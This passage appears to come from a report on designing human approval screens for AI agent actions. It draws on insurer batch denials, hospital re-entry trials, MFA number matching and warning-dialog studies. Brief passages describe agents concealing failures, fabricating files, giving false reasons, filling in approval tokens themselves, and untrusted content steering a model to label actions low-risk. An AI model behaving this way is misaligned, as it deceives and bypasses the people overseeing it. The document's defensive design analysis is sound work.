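Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic states that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program the agent gives it, so a rule that permits every Python command also permits a Python program that deletes the user's files. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these percentages refer to all users or only to those with a rule, so between about a quarter and a half of all active command-line users had given the agent near-blanket permission.

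Many of them may not have realised how much they were allowing. Claude Code's auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules because they would let commands skip its automated check.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* points out that "always allow" clicks only add to what the agent may do. A user who clicks it once a week will have about 50 permissions after a year, some for projects that ended long ago. Software could create rules like these automatically by learning from past approvals. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or deadline pressure, so the software could turn a tired user's habits into permanent rules.

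At 40 requests a day, a standing approval for refunds under $50 would cover 10,000 requests in a year of 250 working days. With a 1% error rate, about 100 of those refunds would be wrong, costing up to $5,000. That may be a reasonable price for avoiding 10,000 decisions. But if the agent misread the refund policy and nobody noticed all year, the loss could reach $500,000, the same as the loss from one wrong severe request.

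Limits make such a rule much safer. It could expire after a month, or stop once the agent has issued $2,000 of refunds, until the reviewer renews it. Copilot CLI and the coding agent Codex separate permission for one action from permission for a session or longer, so the user can at least choose a shorter approval.

### Batch-signed denials at Cigna

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that the American health insurer Cigna combined a fixed rule with batch signatures. Cigna kept a list of tests and treatments it accepted for each diagnosis. Software called PxDx flagged claims that did not match the list, and a company doctor signed the denials in batches. A bad request here is a proposal to deny a claim that Cigna should have paid.

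According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At one minute per claim, the work would have taken 5,000 hours instead of about 100. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Former employees said the doctors did not see patients' records.

One patient's case shows what a doctor could miss this way. Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test because it was not "medically necessary", although the test had confirmed a deficiency. He appealed, and Cigna paid after an independent reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal, so few such mistakes would have been discovered.

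In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx system. It estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Because the savings would come from many small denials, the decision to add the test mattered far more than any one signature on a denial.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a later statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), Cigna added that the review happens after treatment, that most patients pay nothing extra if it denies the claim, and that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". ProPublica could not determine how many claims the system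 approved, so the 300,000 denials do not show how often the system or the doctors were wrong.

Policyholders sued Cigna in California in 2023. Their health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued in its request to dismiss the case that its doctors met this requirement by using PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed in March 2025. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he wrote that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language.

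The judge let the plaintiffs pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members, and let some pursue unfair competition claims. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them, and he dismissed three plaintiffs' claims because Cigna had evidence that PxDx had not handled their cases. A judge at this stage decides only whether the allegations could support a lawsuit, so the ruling did not establish that Cigna had broken the law.

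In August 2026, both sides proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that the plaintiffs ask on 29 October 2026 to represent all affected policyholders, subject to the judge's approval. The existing schedule put the trial on 30 November 2027. A second proposed class action is under way in Connecticut, where Cigna has argued that the suit relies on a "misleading" news article, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023).

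### When one decision can cover many requests

One decision can cover a batch if the reviewer has good reason to give every request the same answer. The requests must match on every fact that could change that answer, or the reviewer must be able to see where they differ. The 40 refunds meet this condition if the card, amount, order and reason are enough to decide them. If ProPublica's account is right, the Cigna denials did not meet it, because the decisive facts could be in a medical record that the doctor never opened.

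The organisation must also be able to afford the loss if every approval in the batch is wrong. In the 200-request example, the reviewer should decide the four severe requests and 36 moderate ones one at a time, even if some have identical wording. The 160 routine requests could form four batches with up to $2,000 at risk in each.

Because sampling misses most isolated errors, the organisation needs another way to find them after approval. People denied money may appeal, though few did at Cigna. People who wrongly receive a refund have even less reason to complain, so the organisation would have to check its accounts for those errors.

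A batch approval should apply only to the requests on the list, as the reviewer saw them. If the agent later adds a refund or changes an amount, the new or changed request needs its own decision.

Even under these conditions, a batch decision may add little. If errors are independent, checking five requests in each of the four batches prevents about $10 of the $80 expected daily loss but costs $20 of the reviewer's time. The decision is worth more if the reviewer might discover an error shared across requests and stop the whole batch. If no finding would make the reviewer stop the batch, the organisation might as well release the requests automatically and have someone read a random sample.

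## Does retyping a confirmation make people check?

A reviewer has to decide the four severe requests one at a time, so batching doesn't help with them. Many systems make people type a confirmation token for decisions like these. GitHub, for example, makes an owner type a repository's name before deleting it. Typing takes longer than clicking, but people can type a name without thinking about what it refers to. The closest thing to a direct test of whether retyping makes people check comes from hospitals.

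### Re-entering a patient's details

A doctor who orders a drug on a computer sometimes has the wrong patient's record open. Adelman, Kalkut and Schechter (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, tested two ways to prevent this in a randomised trial that ran from December 2010 to June 2011. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, the researchers randomly assigned the staff who place orders in a large hospital system to one of three groups:

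- In the control group, the order screen opened as usual.
- In the one-click group, an alert displayed the patient's name, sex and age, and the doctor had to click once to confirm them.
- In the re-entry group, the software blocked the order screen until the doctor typed the patient's initials, sex and age.

Requiring a click reduced wrong-patient orders by 16%, while requiring re-entry reduced them by 41%. Both alerts addressed the patient's identity at the same point, so the trial comes close to isolating the added effect of typing.

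Retyping the patient's details could have helped in two ways. A doctor who copied them from the screen had to look at them, and may have noticed that they belonged to the wrong patient. If she typed them from memory instead, the software could compare them with the open record. It could then reject the details of a 70-year-old man when a 34-year-old woman's record was open, even if the doctor never looked at the name on the screen.

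The trial's results don't separate these effects, and an approval screen may produce only the first. Such screens usually print the name to type beside the box, so the approver copies it and the entry always matches. To add the comparison, the software would have to ask the approver which database they expect to delete before showing the one the agent chose.

### The errors the trial could count

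Hospitals have no list of all their wrong-patient orders, so researchers counted a pattern that such orders often leave. ECRI's *Two Interventions to Reduce Wrong-Patient CPOE Orders* (2012) describes this retract-and-reorder measure. It flags an order that a doctor enters, retracts within 10 minutes, and then places for a different patient within 10 minutes of the retraction. With this measure, the researchers estimated that staff at four hospitals placed 5,246 wrong-patient orders in 2009, or about 14 a day.

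The measure has since become common. It was one of the two most widely used methods in the 15 papers that Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023) reviewed in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*.

This measure is seriously limited, though, because it finds only the errors that doctors notice and correct themselves. Suppose doctors place 100 orders for the wrong patient, notice 60 within ten minutes and never notice the other 40. If re-entry prevented 41% of the first group and none of the second, total wrong-patient orders would fall by about 25%, but all 40 unnoticed orders would still go ahead.

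The true effect is probably better than that. When a doctor clicks on the wrong line of a patient list, re-entry gives her a chance to catch the slip, whether or not she would have noticed it later. Re-entry is less likely to help a doctor who has confused two patients in her mind, since she will type the details of the patient whose record is open.

A token also has to be different for things people are likely to confuse. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* reports that wrong-patient errors were significantly more common in neonatal intensive care units than in general pediatric units. Newborns in one unit are all the same age in years, and if twins also share initials and sex, re-entering those three details would not distinguish them.

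An organisation could apply a version of this measure to its own approval queue by counting how often a reviewer undoes an approval within ten minutes and then approves a similar request with a different target. The count would cover only reversible actions, so it would give little information about the deletions and payments that most need checking.

### Follow-ups in emergency departments

Doctors in emergency departments constantly switch between patients and more often place orders for the wrong one. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a pilot at a hospital in the Bronx, New York, where doctors had to enter the patient's initials and year of birth before each order. Near misses fell by 35% over eight weeks. The pilot had no control group, so part of the fall could have come from staff knowing about the project or from ordinary variation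 between two-month periods.

Green and colleagues tested a forced pause instead of retyping in five New York emergency departments. At the start of each ordering session, a dialog displayed the patient's full name, birth date and record number, and doctors could not close it for 2.5 seconds. According to NEJM Journal Watch, wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders. The reduction was still 25% two years later, according to The Hospitalist. The researchers compared periods before and after the change, with a parallel control, but didn't assign doctors at random.

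These results seem to conflict with the visual-search experiments in which making people wait did not stop them missing rare targets. Wrong-patient orders are also rare. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, which found fewer errors when the record displayed the patient's photograph, cites studies in which staff placed more than 99.9% of orders for the right patient. The results probably differ because the doctor did not have to search for anything. The dialog showed her which patient the order was for, and she already knew which patient she meant to treat.

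An approver who pauses over an opaque command has neither advantage. Waiting 2.5 seconds before approving "python3 setup.py" doesn't show them what the script will do.

### What typing a token proves

Tokens differ in what a person must have seen or done to type them correctly:

| Token | Example | What a correct entry proves | What the approver may still have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed word | "DELETE" | The approver made an effort | Everything in the request |
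| The target's name | "orders-live" | The approver saw the name | What the target contains, and whether it has a backup |
| A value found only in the details | The number of records to be deleted | The approver opened the details and found the value | Everything else in the details |
| A number shown on another screen | The number on a login page | The approver can see the session that sent the request | Who controls the session, or what it will do next |

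Requiring people to type a fixed word prevents accidental clicks and gives them a moment to reconsider. But the word is the same for a harmless deletion and a disastrous one, so someone who makes many deletions will soon type it automatically.

The target's name changes from one request to the next. In the earlier example of two databases with nearly identical deletion commands, an approver who had to type "orders-live" would have to type the one word that differs. But an approver who doesn't know that "live" means real customer orders could type the name correctly and learn nothing. If approvers had to type the number of records instead, someone expecting to delete 200 test orders would have to type 50,000.

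The software can't display that number beside the box, or the approver will copy it without opening the details. It also has to choose the right value for the approver to type. Typing the number of records draws attention to the size of a deletion and possibly away from its date range, where the mistake might be.

### Number matching in login approvals

Many login systems ask people to copy a number from another screen. Companies often protect accounts with multi-factor authentication (MFA), which adds a second step after the password, such as approving the login in a phone app. An attacker who has stolen an employee's password can trigger approval requests repeatedly until the employee approves one by mistake or to make them stop. Security specialists call this an MFA fatigue attack.

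In September 2022, Uber disclosed an attack of this kind. Someone had repeatedly tried to log in with a contractor's password, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor. The contractor eventually accepted one.

With number matching, the login page displays a number, typically two digits, and the employee must type it into the app. During an attack, the number appears on the attacker's screen, where the employee can't see it. Tapping "approve" by reflex lets the attacker in every time, but typing a random two-digit number does so only about 1 time in 100. Over twenty random guesses, the chance of at least one match is still about 18%, so the system should also limit the number of attempts. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for approval requests in its Authenticator app in May 2023.

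The protection comes from the design and does not depend on employees becoming more careful. It fails if the attacker phones the employee, claims to be from the IT department and reads out the number, or if the attacker lures the employee to a fake login page that shows the number from the real one.

Number matching works for logins because a bad request comes from somebody else's session, and the number lets the user detect that. An AI agent's bad requests usually come from the same session as its good ones, so the number would match for both. Number matching could still help a person who runs five agents at once avoid approving a request from the wrong one. It would be useless to a dedicated reviewer who never sees the agents' screens.

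### Typing the decisive field

Hospital re-entry and number matching both concern identity. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) studied decisions about whether to install software or grant it access to files, which are closer to the decisions in an agent's approval queue.

In their first experiment, people recruited online believed they were evaluating games. One game appeared to need a new version of a Microsoft program, and a dialog asked whether to install it. The dialog showed the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" to half of the participants and as "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with zeros in place of the o's, to the rest. The dialog came in 12 designs, and 2,277 people reached it. The table gives the results for six of the designs.

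| Dialog | Installed from the genuine publisher | Installed from the fake one | Installed from the fake one and could not identify it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 61% | 51% |
| Pop-up asking the user to look at the publisher | 68% | 55% | 46% |
| Publisher in yellow on black | 65% | 39% | 32% |
| Swipe the mouse across the publisher's name | 56% | 36% | 26% |
| Animation leading to the publisher, with a five-second delay | 60% | 31% | 15% |
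| Type the publisher's name | 60% | 32% | 8% |

With the plain dialog, people were almost as likely to install from the fake publisher as from the real one, which is rubber-stamping. Requiring them to type nearly halved installations from the fake publisher and hardly affected those from the real one. Each percentage comes from only about 100 people, so small differences between designs are unreliable.

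Of the 96 people who saw the fake publisher in the typing condition, 31 typed its name and still installed the software. Afterwards, 23 of these 31 picked the fake publisher correctly from a list, so they had read the name and gone ahead anyway. The other eight couldn't identify the name they had just typed. In pilot tests, people who read the name and installed the software anyway often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

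In a second experiment, with 573 people, a game's dialog asked permission for either a harmless website cookie or access to every file on the computer. With the plain dialog, 57% granted the harmless request and 51% the dangerous one. When people had to type the permission, the shares fell to 23% and 7%. Typing stopped most of the dangerous grants, but also more than half of the harmless ones. The two typing groups were small, with only 30 and 28 people.

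Delay alone did even less to help people tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. With an animation and a five-second wait, people granted 36% of harmless requests and 27% of dangerous ones. With a ten-second wait, they granted 24% and 19%. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues concluded that the extra five seconds helped little, because it put people off both kinds of request equally. Retyping a fixed confirmation word might have the same effect, since it adds effort without directing people to any fact about the request.

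### Does typing still work after twenty dialogs?

Each person saw only one dialog in those experiments, but an approver sees many. In their third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues asked people to dismiss as many identical dialogs as they could in five minutes. A status field counted the dialogs, and "yes" was the only available answer. Halfway through, an instruction to press "no" and finish early replaced the count.

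Only 14% of people with the plain dialog followed the instruction the first time it appeared, and 61% never did, even though it later switched to capital letters. The first-time rate was 58% among people who had to swipe across the field and 73% among those who had to type its contents. It was only 15% among those who saw the field highlighted in yellow on black, which had looked promising in the first experiment.

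These people did not have to judge anything, because the field contained instructions for what to do. The experiment therefore measures whether people read a field, and reading is necessary but not sufficient for a good decision. People who found the typing tedious may also have been more eager to try "no" as soon as it became available.

In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated the task with different amounts of practice to see whether the benefit wore off. With the plain dialog, heavy repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to a third. Repetition had no such effect when people had to swipe across the field or type its contents.

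Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) later retested the plain and swipe versions in *Replication*. The table compares the shares of people who followed the instruction when they first saw it.

| Dialogs seen before the change | Plain, 2014 | Swipe, 2014 | Plain, 2019 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

In the replication, the swipe lost some of its effect. The fall from 55% to 37% is larger than chance would usually produce in groups of about 90. But in both studies, people who had to swipe were still about two and a half times as likely to notice the change after 20 dialogs as people with the plain dialog. Busse and colleagues did not repeat the typing condition, so the claim that typing resists habituation rests on the original study.

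They also ran a version in which mistakes cost money. Each dialog guarded an inspirational quotation, which people were supposed to open if the University of Bonn had signed it and refuse if the signer was "Unknown". Some of the 1,236 participants earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost everything they had earned if they accepted an unknown signer. (The researchers offered everyone the full amount in the end.)

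Money at stake reduced the share of wrong answers by 12 to 14 percentage points. The swipe made no clear difference for people who started with one or three good dialogs, but it reduced wrong answers by about 18 points among those who started with 20. Bad dialogs were also much rarer in the last group, at about one in twenty, so the swipe may have helped there as much because bad dialogs were rare as because good ones were repeated.

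All of this repetition took place within a few minutes, so Green's two-year result is better evidence of how long an effect lasts in daily work. But that result concerns a pause before a very simple question, and none of these studies followed people who retyped database names every day for two years.

### What the typing costs

*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that retyping added 6.6 seconds in Adelman's trial. In the Bronx pilot, it added 6.2 seconds at first and 4.0 for doctors who were used to it. At 6.6 seconds per request, retyping would take 22 minutes a day if required for all 200 requests in the running example, or 26 seconds if required only for the four severe ones.

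If a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, each retyping costs 11 cents. It pays for itself if it raises the catch rate enough to prevent 11 cents of expected loss:

| Class | Risk score | Rise in the catch rate that pays for the typing |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | $10,000 | 0.001 percentage points |
| Moderate | $40 | 0.3 percentage points |
| Routine | $0.50 | 22 percentage points |

For severe requests, almost any improvement is worth the time. Suppose a reviewer stops 17% of bad severe requests, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands early in a session. After a single dialog, the swipe raised the response rate by a factor of 1.2 in 2014 and 1.9 in the replication. If typing a token raised this reviewer's catch rate by the same factors, the rate would reach between 21% and 33%, preventing an extra $1,500 to $6,400 of expected loss a day. The typing would take only 26 seconds, but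 at least two thirds of the severe loss would remain.

Requiring tokens for routine requests is a poor choice, even if the benefit would just about justify the typing time. Routine requests make up 160 of the 200, so a reviewer who had to confirm them all would mostly practice typing tokens on requests that hardly matter. By the time a severe request arrived, typing the name might be as automatic as clicking.

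Small delays also add up when errors are rare. The dialog in Green's study took an average of 2.1 minutes a shift, which NEJM Journal Watch puts at 1.5 hours of doctors' time for each error prevented. The study counted errors with the retract-and-reorder measure, so these were mostly mistakes that the doctor would have corrected within minutes anyway. Preventing an error that would have reached a patient could take much more or less time, depending on how often the dialog also stopped mistakes that doctors never notice.

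### Copying, pasting and typing by habit

The quickest way to avoid typing a token is to copy the name and paste it into the box, so Bravo-Lillo and colleagues disabled pasting. An organisation can do the same, but blocking paste for a 30-character identifier mostly causes typing errors. A few characters that distinguish the target from its neighbours, such as "live", would be easier to type and more likely to be noticed.

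An AI agent that can operate the approver's browser or terminal could fill in the token itself. It might do so without any intent to deceive, because it can't finish its task until the token is entered. The approver should therefore enter the token on a device or in an account that the agent can't control.

Requiring a written reason prevents habitual approval no better than requiring a fixed word, because people can type "ok" or "needed" every time. Many of the reasons that doctors in Shanghai wrote to get prescriptions through may have been like this. With a token, software can at least check that the person typed the correct one.

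Even requiring some response may not change the decision. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, studied doctors who ordered the blood thinner warfarin together with a common type of painkiller, a combination that can cause bleeding. Doctors who had to answer an alert were no less likely to go ahead with the combination than doctors who saw a passive alert. They may have already known the risk and judged it acceptable, in which case responding would give them no new reason to stop.

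### When the obstacle delays care

A stronger obstacle can change decisions, but it also delays legitimate requests, as it did in the Philadelphia trial of a nearly complete block on ordering warfarin with an antibiotic. Prescribers usually have to phone the pharmacy to get past such a block.

Penn Medicine reports that the trial's clinicians ordered 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs, which set off 342 alerts. About 194 of the alerts were in the group that faced the block. Judging by the difference between the two groups, the block held back about 85 more orders than the ordinary procedure would have. It also delayed treatment for four patients, about one for every 21 of those additional orders.

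Those delays did no harm, but both drugs treat serious conditions, and a longer trial could have had a worse outcome. Strom, who led the trial, said in HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good?* that hard alerts "should be used extremely judiciously". He said they would suit a case such as a pregnant woman being prescribed isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects.

A confirmation token normally delays an urgent request by only a few seconds, but the delay depends on how easily the approver can find the value to type. If that value is the number of affected records, and it appears only in a system the on-call engineer can't open, the engineer can't approve the request, and the failed server stays down until someone with access is available.

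## What should an approver have to see before deciding?

A confirmation token can send an approver to the details of a request, but this only helps if the details include the fact that should change the decision. In an earlier example, an agent asks to delete 50,000 customer records that have no backup, with $500,000 at stake. Suppose a support manager had asked it to delete customers who had been inactive for five years, but it selected everyone whose account was more than five years old, many of whom may still order every month.

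A plain prompt would show the approver the description "Remove inactive customers" and this command:

`DELETE FROM customers WHERE created_at < '2021-10-01'`

An approver who knows SQL, the language of the command, might notice that the command uses the wrong date. But the description makes the command look right, and neither the command nor the description gives the number of records or mentions the missing backup.

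### A screen for one deletion

A forced-context screen for the same request could contain seven items. All the details are invented.

| Item | What the approver sees | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | The full command, as it will run | The saved tool call |
| Target and size | Live customer database, 50,000 of 180,000 customers | An inventory of databases, and a count using the command's own condition |
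| Before and after | Customers who ordered in the past year: 96,000 now, 65,000 afterwards | A trial run |
| Reversibility | No backup, so the deletion is permanent | The backup system |
| Who asked, and why | Support manager, 5 October: "Remove customers who have been inactive for five years" | The log of instructions |
| Doubts | The instruction concerns inactivity, but the command uses the date the account was created | The automated check |
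| If rejected | No records change, and the agent waits for new instructions | The gate's settings |

Even an approver who can't read the command can spot the mistake from the before-and-after counts, because 31,000 of the supposedly inactive customers ordered something in the past year. AWS says it is a common mistake to show reviewers only the proposed action, and recommends also showing the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences.

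The screen should quote the manager's instruction word for word, because a paraphrase by the agent could repeat any misunderstanding the agent has. If the instruction came from an email or web page that the agent read, the screen should identify that source. It should also show what will happen after a rejection, because an approver who thinks that rejecting the request will ruin a night's work has a reason to approve it.

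A specific doubt is more useful than a confidence score because the approver can investigate it. But if the automated check finds nothing wrong, a green "no problems found" message could encourage automation bias. It would be safer to leave that item blank or to show the check's verdict after the approver has answered.

### Facts the agent should not supply

The agent's own summary would have been wrong here even without any intent to mislead, because it would have repeated the agent's mistake and described the job as removing inactive customers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also cites research in which agents gave reasons that had not driven their actions, and concealed failures by substituting sources or fabricating files. AWS advises showing reviewers the agent's reasoning, but that reasoning may be misleading too.

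Training could make the summaries worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that if developers treat each approval as a sign of success, agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. The paper predicts this from the incentive and does not measure how often it happens.

The software should therefore compute the target, size, effects and reversibility from the action itself. For a deletion, it can count the records that match the command's condition. A count can miss side effects, such as the database automatically deleting a customer's orders along with the customer. To find those, the software can run the deletion on a recent copy of the database and compare the copy before and after.

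The number of records may change while the request waits. The software should count again just before the deletion runs, and cancel the approval if the total has grown by more than a small margin. Otherwise someone could approve the deletion of 50,000 records and lose 80,000.

Other actions need different calculations. For an email, the software can list the attachments and any recipients outside the company. For a payment, it can compare the account number with the one the company last used for that supplier. Commands like "python3 setup.py" are harder to assess because their effects depend on the script they run. The software could run the script in an isolated copy of the system and list the files it changes, although a malicious script might behave differently there. If the software can't work out the effects, the screen should list them as unknown instead of substituting the agent's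 description.

Having a second language model write the summary would remove some errors, but not all. AWS warns against letting a language model decide an action's risk class if it reads the same untrusted content as the request, because that content could lead it to mark the action as low-risk. Untrusted content, such as a web page, could also lead a model to write a reassuring summary. AWS recommends using fixed rules to decide the risk class, with the model's assessment as an optional addition.

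The screen can still include the agent's explanation below the computed facts, labelled as the agent's, because only the agent can explain why it chose this method. The explanation should appear as plain text, so that an agent under an attacker's control can't format a sentence to look like a computed fact.

### Making the approver use the facts

An approver may click past a screen even when it contains every decisive fact. The simplest remedy is to keep the approve button inactive until the approver opens the details. This proves only that the details were on the screen, and after a few days opening them may become automatic. Some confirmation tokens require the approver to supply a value from the details, which is harder to do without looking at them.

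Another way is to replace "approve" and "reject" with a choice between actions. For the deletion, the options could be to delete the 50,000 records, move them to an archive for 90 days, or return the job to the agent. None should be preselected. Choosing between deleting and archiving requires the approver to think about whether the company might need the records again, which a yes-or-no question doesn't. The organisation should write the standard options for each type of action, because an agent that writes its own could offer only bad alternatives to the one it prefers.

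The approver can also record a judgement before seeing the proposal. The screen would first show only the manager's instruction, and the approver would enter which customers the job should delete. An approver who enters "those with no orders since October 2021" will notice much more easily that the command uses another date. In the radiography experiment described earlier, participants gave their own diagnosis first, and wrong AI feedback did relatively little damage. The method is slow, though, and it requires an approver who knows enough about the job to say what it should do.

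### An experiment with pictures of meals

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think before they accept a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known test of them with AI advice and analyses the answers of 199 people recruited online. Each person looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers and misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

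Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In one version, they also saw the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them click to see the suggestion, answer first and then decide whether to change their answer, or wait 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear. Another group had no AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
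|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong. But people with no AI still did much better on the same questions, so forcing removed only part of the harm from bad advice. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference compared with the explanation alone.

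The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another either. A 30-second wait worked about as well as the other two, although delays had helped little in the visual-search and dialog experiments. People in this study waited before they saw the suggestion, with the meal in front of them, so they could work out their own answer. A countdown on the approve button starts after the approver has seen the agent's proposal, too late for them to form an answer without its influence.

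Forcing did not improve accuracy over all questions, which suggests that it made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate suggestions and 67% with forcing. The five-point gap is small enough to be chance. If the gap is real, forcing would cause more mistakes than it prevents when the AI is rarely wrong. With an AI that was wrong on 2% of questions, it would prevent about 0.4 mistakes per 100 questions and cause about 5. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a bad suggestion did at least 13 times as much harm as a mistake made when the AI was right. A severe deletion easily meets that condition, but most routine requests don't.

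### Who disliked it, and who benefited

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They were also slightly less willing to use them often (3.62 versus 3.78), but that difference was not statistically significant. Across the designs, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An organisation that chose its approval screen based on approvers' preferences could therefore end up with the least protective one.

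Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, a personality trait reflecting how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (both the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount at identifying the ingredient, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. People who dislike effortful thinking may therefore still benefit when the screen directs them to a single simple fact.

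### Tests on other decisions and on AI plans

Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people low in need for cognition. Making people think harder does little good if they have nothing to check the advice against, and that may have been the problem here. People can't tell from a case file whether a prediction of violence is correct, the way they can see whether there is rice on a plate.

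The same paper cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. That comparison of effort is a useful test for each item on an approval screen. An approver can compare "31,000 recent customers" with "inactive customers" in seconds, but checking three paragraphs of the agent's reasoning could take longer than writing the command.

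The experiment that most closely resembles approving an AI agent's work used plans for writing tasks. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. An AI had already produced a plan and a draft for each task, and three of the plans contained a deliberate error. Before their final assessment, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

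The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and the group with the what-if question accepted the most. That difference was significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. Asking both questions had no clear benefit. Participants still found the what-if question more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a design based on how helpful users find it.

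Even this modest result is uncertain, because a second analysis in the paper contradicts it. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, that analysis finds that the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of judging a plan correctly. It exactly reverses the order of the four groups and also reverses which tasks people judged more accurately. The researchers may have swapped the codes for correct and incorrect answers in one of the analyses, but the paper doesn't discuss the contradiction. Until they resolve it, the experiment is weak evidence for either question.

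*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) rates the evidence from Buçinca and colleagues as strong, but not the evidence about where to apply it. It recommends interrupting programmers as they accept code, especially when they are moving quickly. That recommendation rests on a study of 20 programmers using suggestions from an AI assistant, and the paper notes that nobody has tested whether it carries over to changes made by autonomous agents. The same caution applies to the deletion screen above.

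### Photographs that interrupt nobody

Some information may help approvers even if they aren't forced to engage with it. Many hospital systems can display a patient's photograph at the top of the record, where the doctor sees it without clicking or waiting. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* examined 2,558,746 orders placed in a Boston emergency department between 2017 and 2019, 23% of them with a photograph available. Doctors quickly retracted an order and placed it for another patient 133 times per 100,000 orders with a photograph and 186 times per 100,000 without one, a rate 28% lower with the photograph. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that the odds of such an error were 43% lower with a photograph.

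Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found a similar result at a children's hospital system in Atlanta. Across 3.4 million ordering sessions, patient photographs were associated with 40% lower adjusted odds of a retract-and-reorder event.

Neither study assigned photographs at random, and the sickest patients were less likely to have one. The hospitals' overall error rates also fit poorly with the estimated effects. In Boston, the share of orders with a photograph grew by about 26 percentage points in the year after the hospital began its campaign to take more photographs. If photographs caused the whole difference of 53 errors per 100,000, the overall rate should have fallen by about 14 per 100,000, but the reported trend amounts to a fall of about 2.

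In Atlanta, the overall rate fell by 24% after the full introduction, from 31.9 to 24.3 per 100,000 sessions. Photographs were probably available for less than a third of sessions in that period, so a 40% reduction in those sessions would explain only about half the fall. Photographs probably help, but other differences seem to have affected both comparisons.

Photographs plausibly help because recognising a familiar face takes almost no effort, and Rzewnicki and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which staff used the banner mainly to check a patient's identity. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which people noticed they had the wrong patient sooner when the record included a photograph. It also describes the revision of the American guide to safe health records, which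 now strongly recommends photographs.

An approval screen for a database can include things the approver would recognise. A coloured banner could mark every live system. For the request to delete 50,000 customers, the screen could list the five largest. A sales manager who saw the company's biggest account there would realise something was wrong without knowing any SQL. An outside reviewer unfamiliar with these customers would learn much less from the list.

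### Limiting doctors to one open record

The photographs added information without adding an obstacle. Hospitals have also tried limiting how many patient records a doctor can have open at once, which adds an obstacle but no information. The earlier version of the American guide recommended a limit of one because experts had long suspected that doctors place orders for the wrong patient when they have several records open and lose track.

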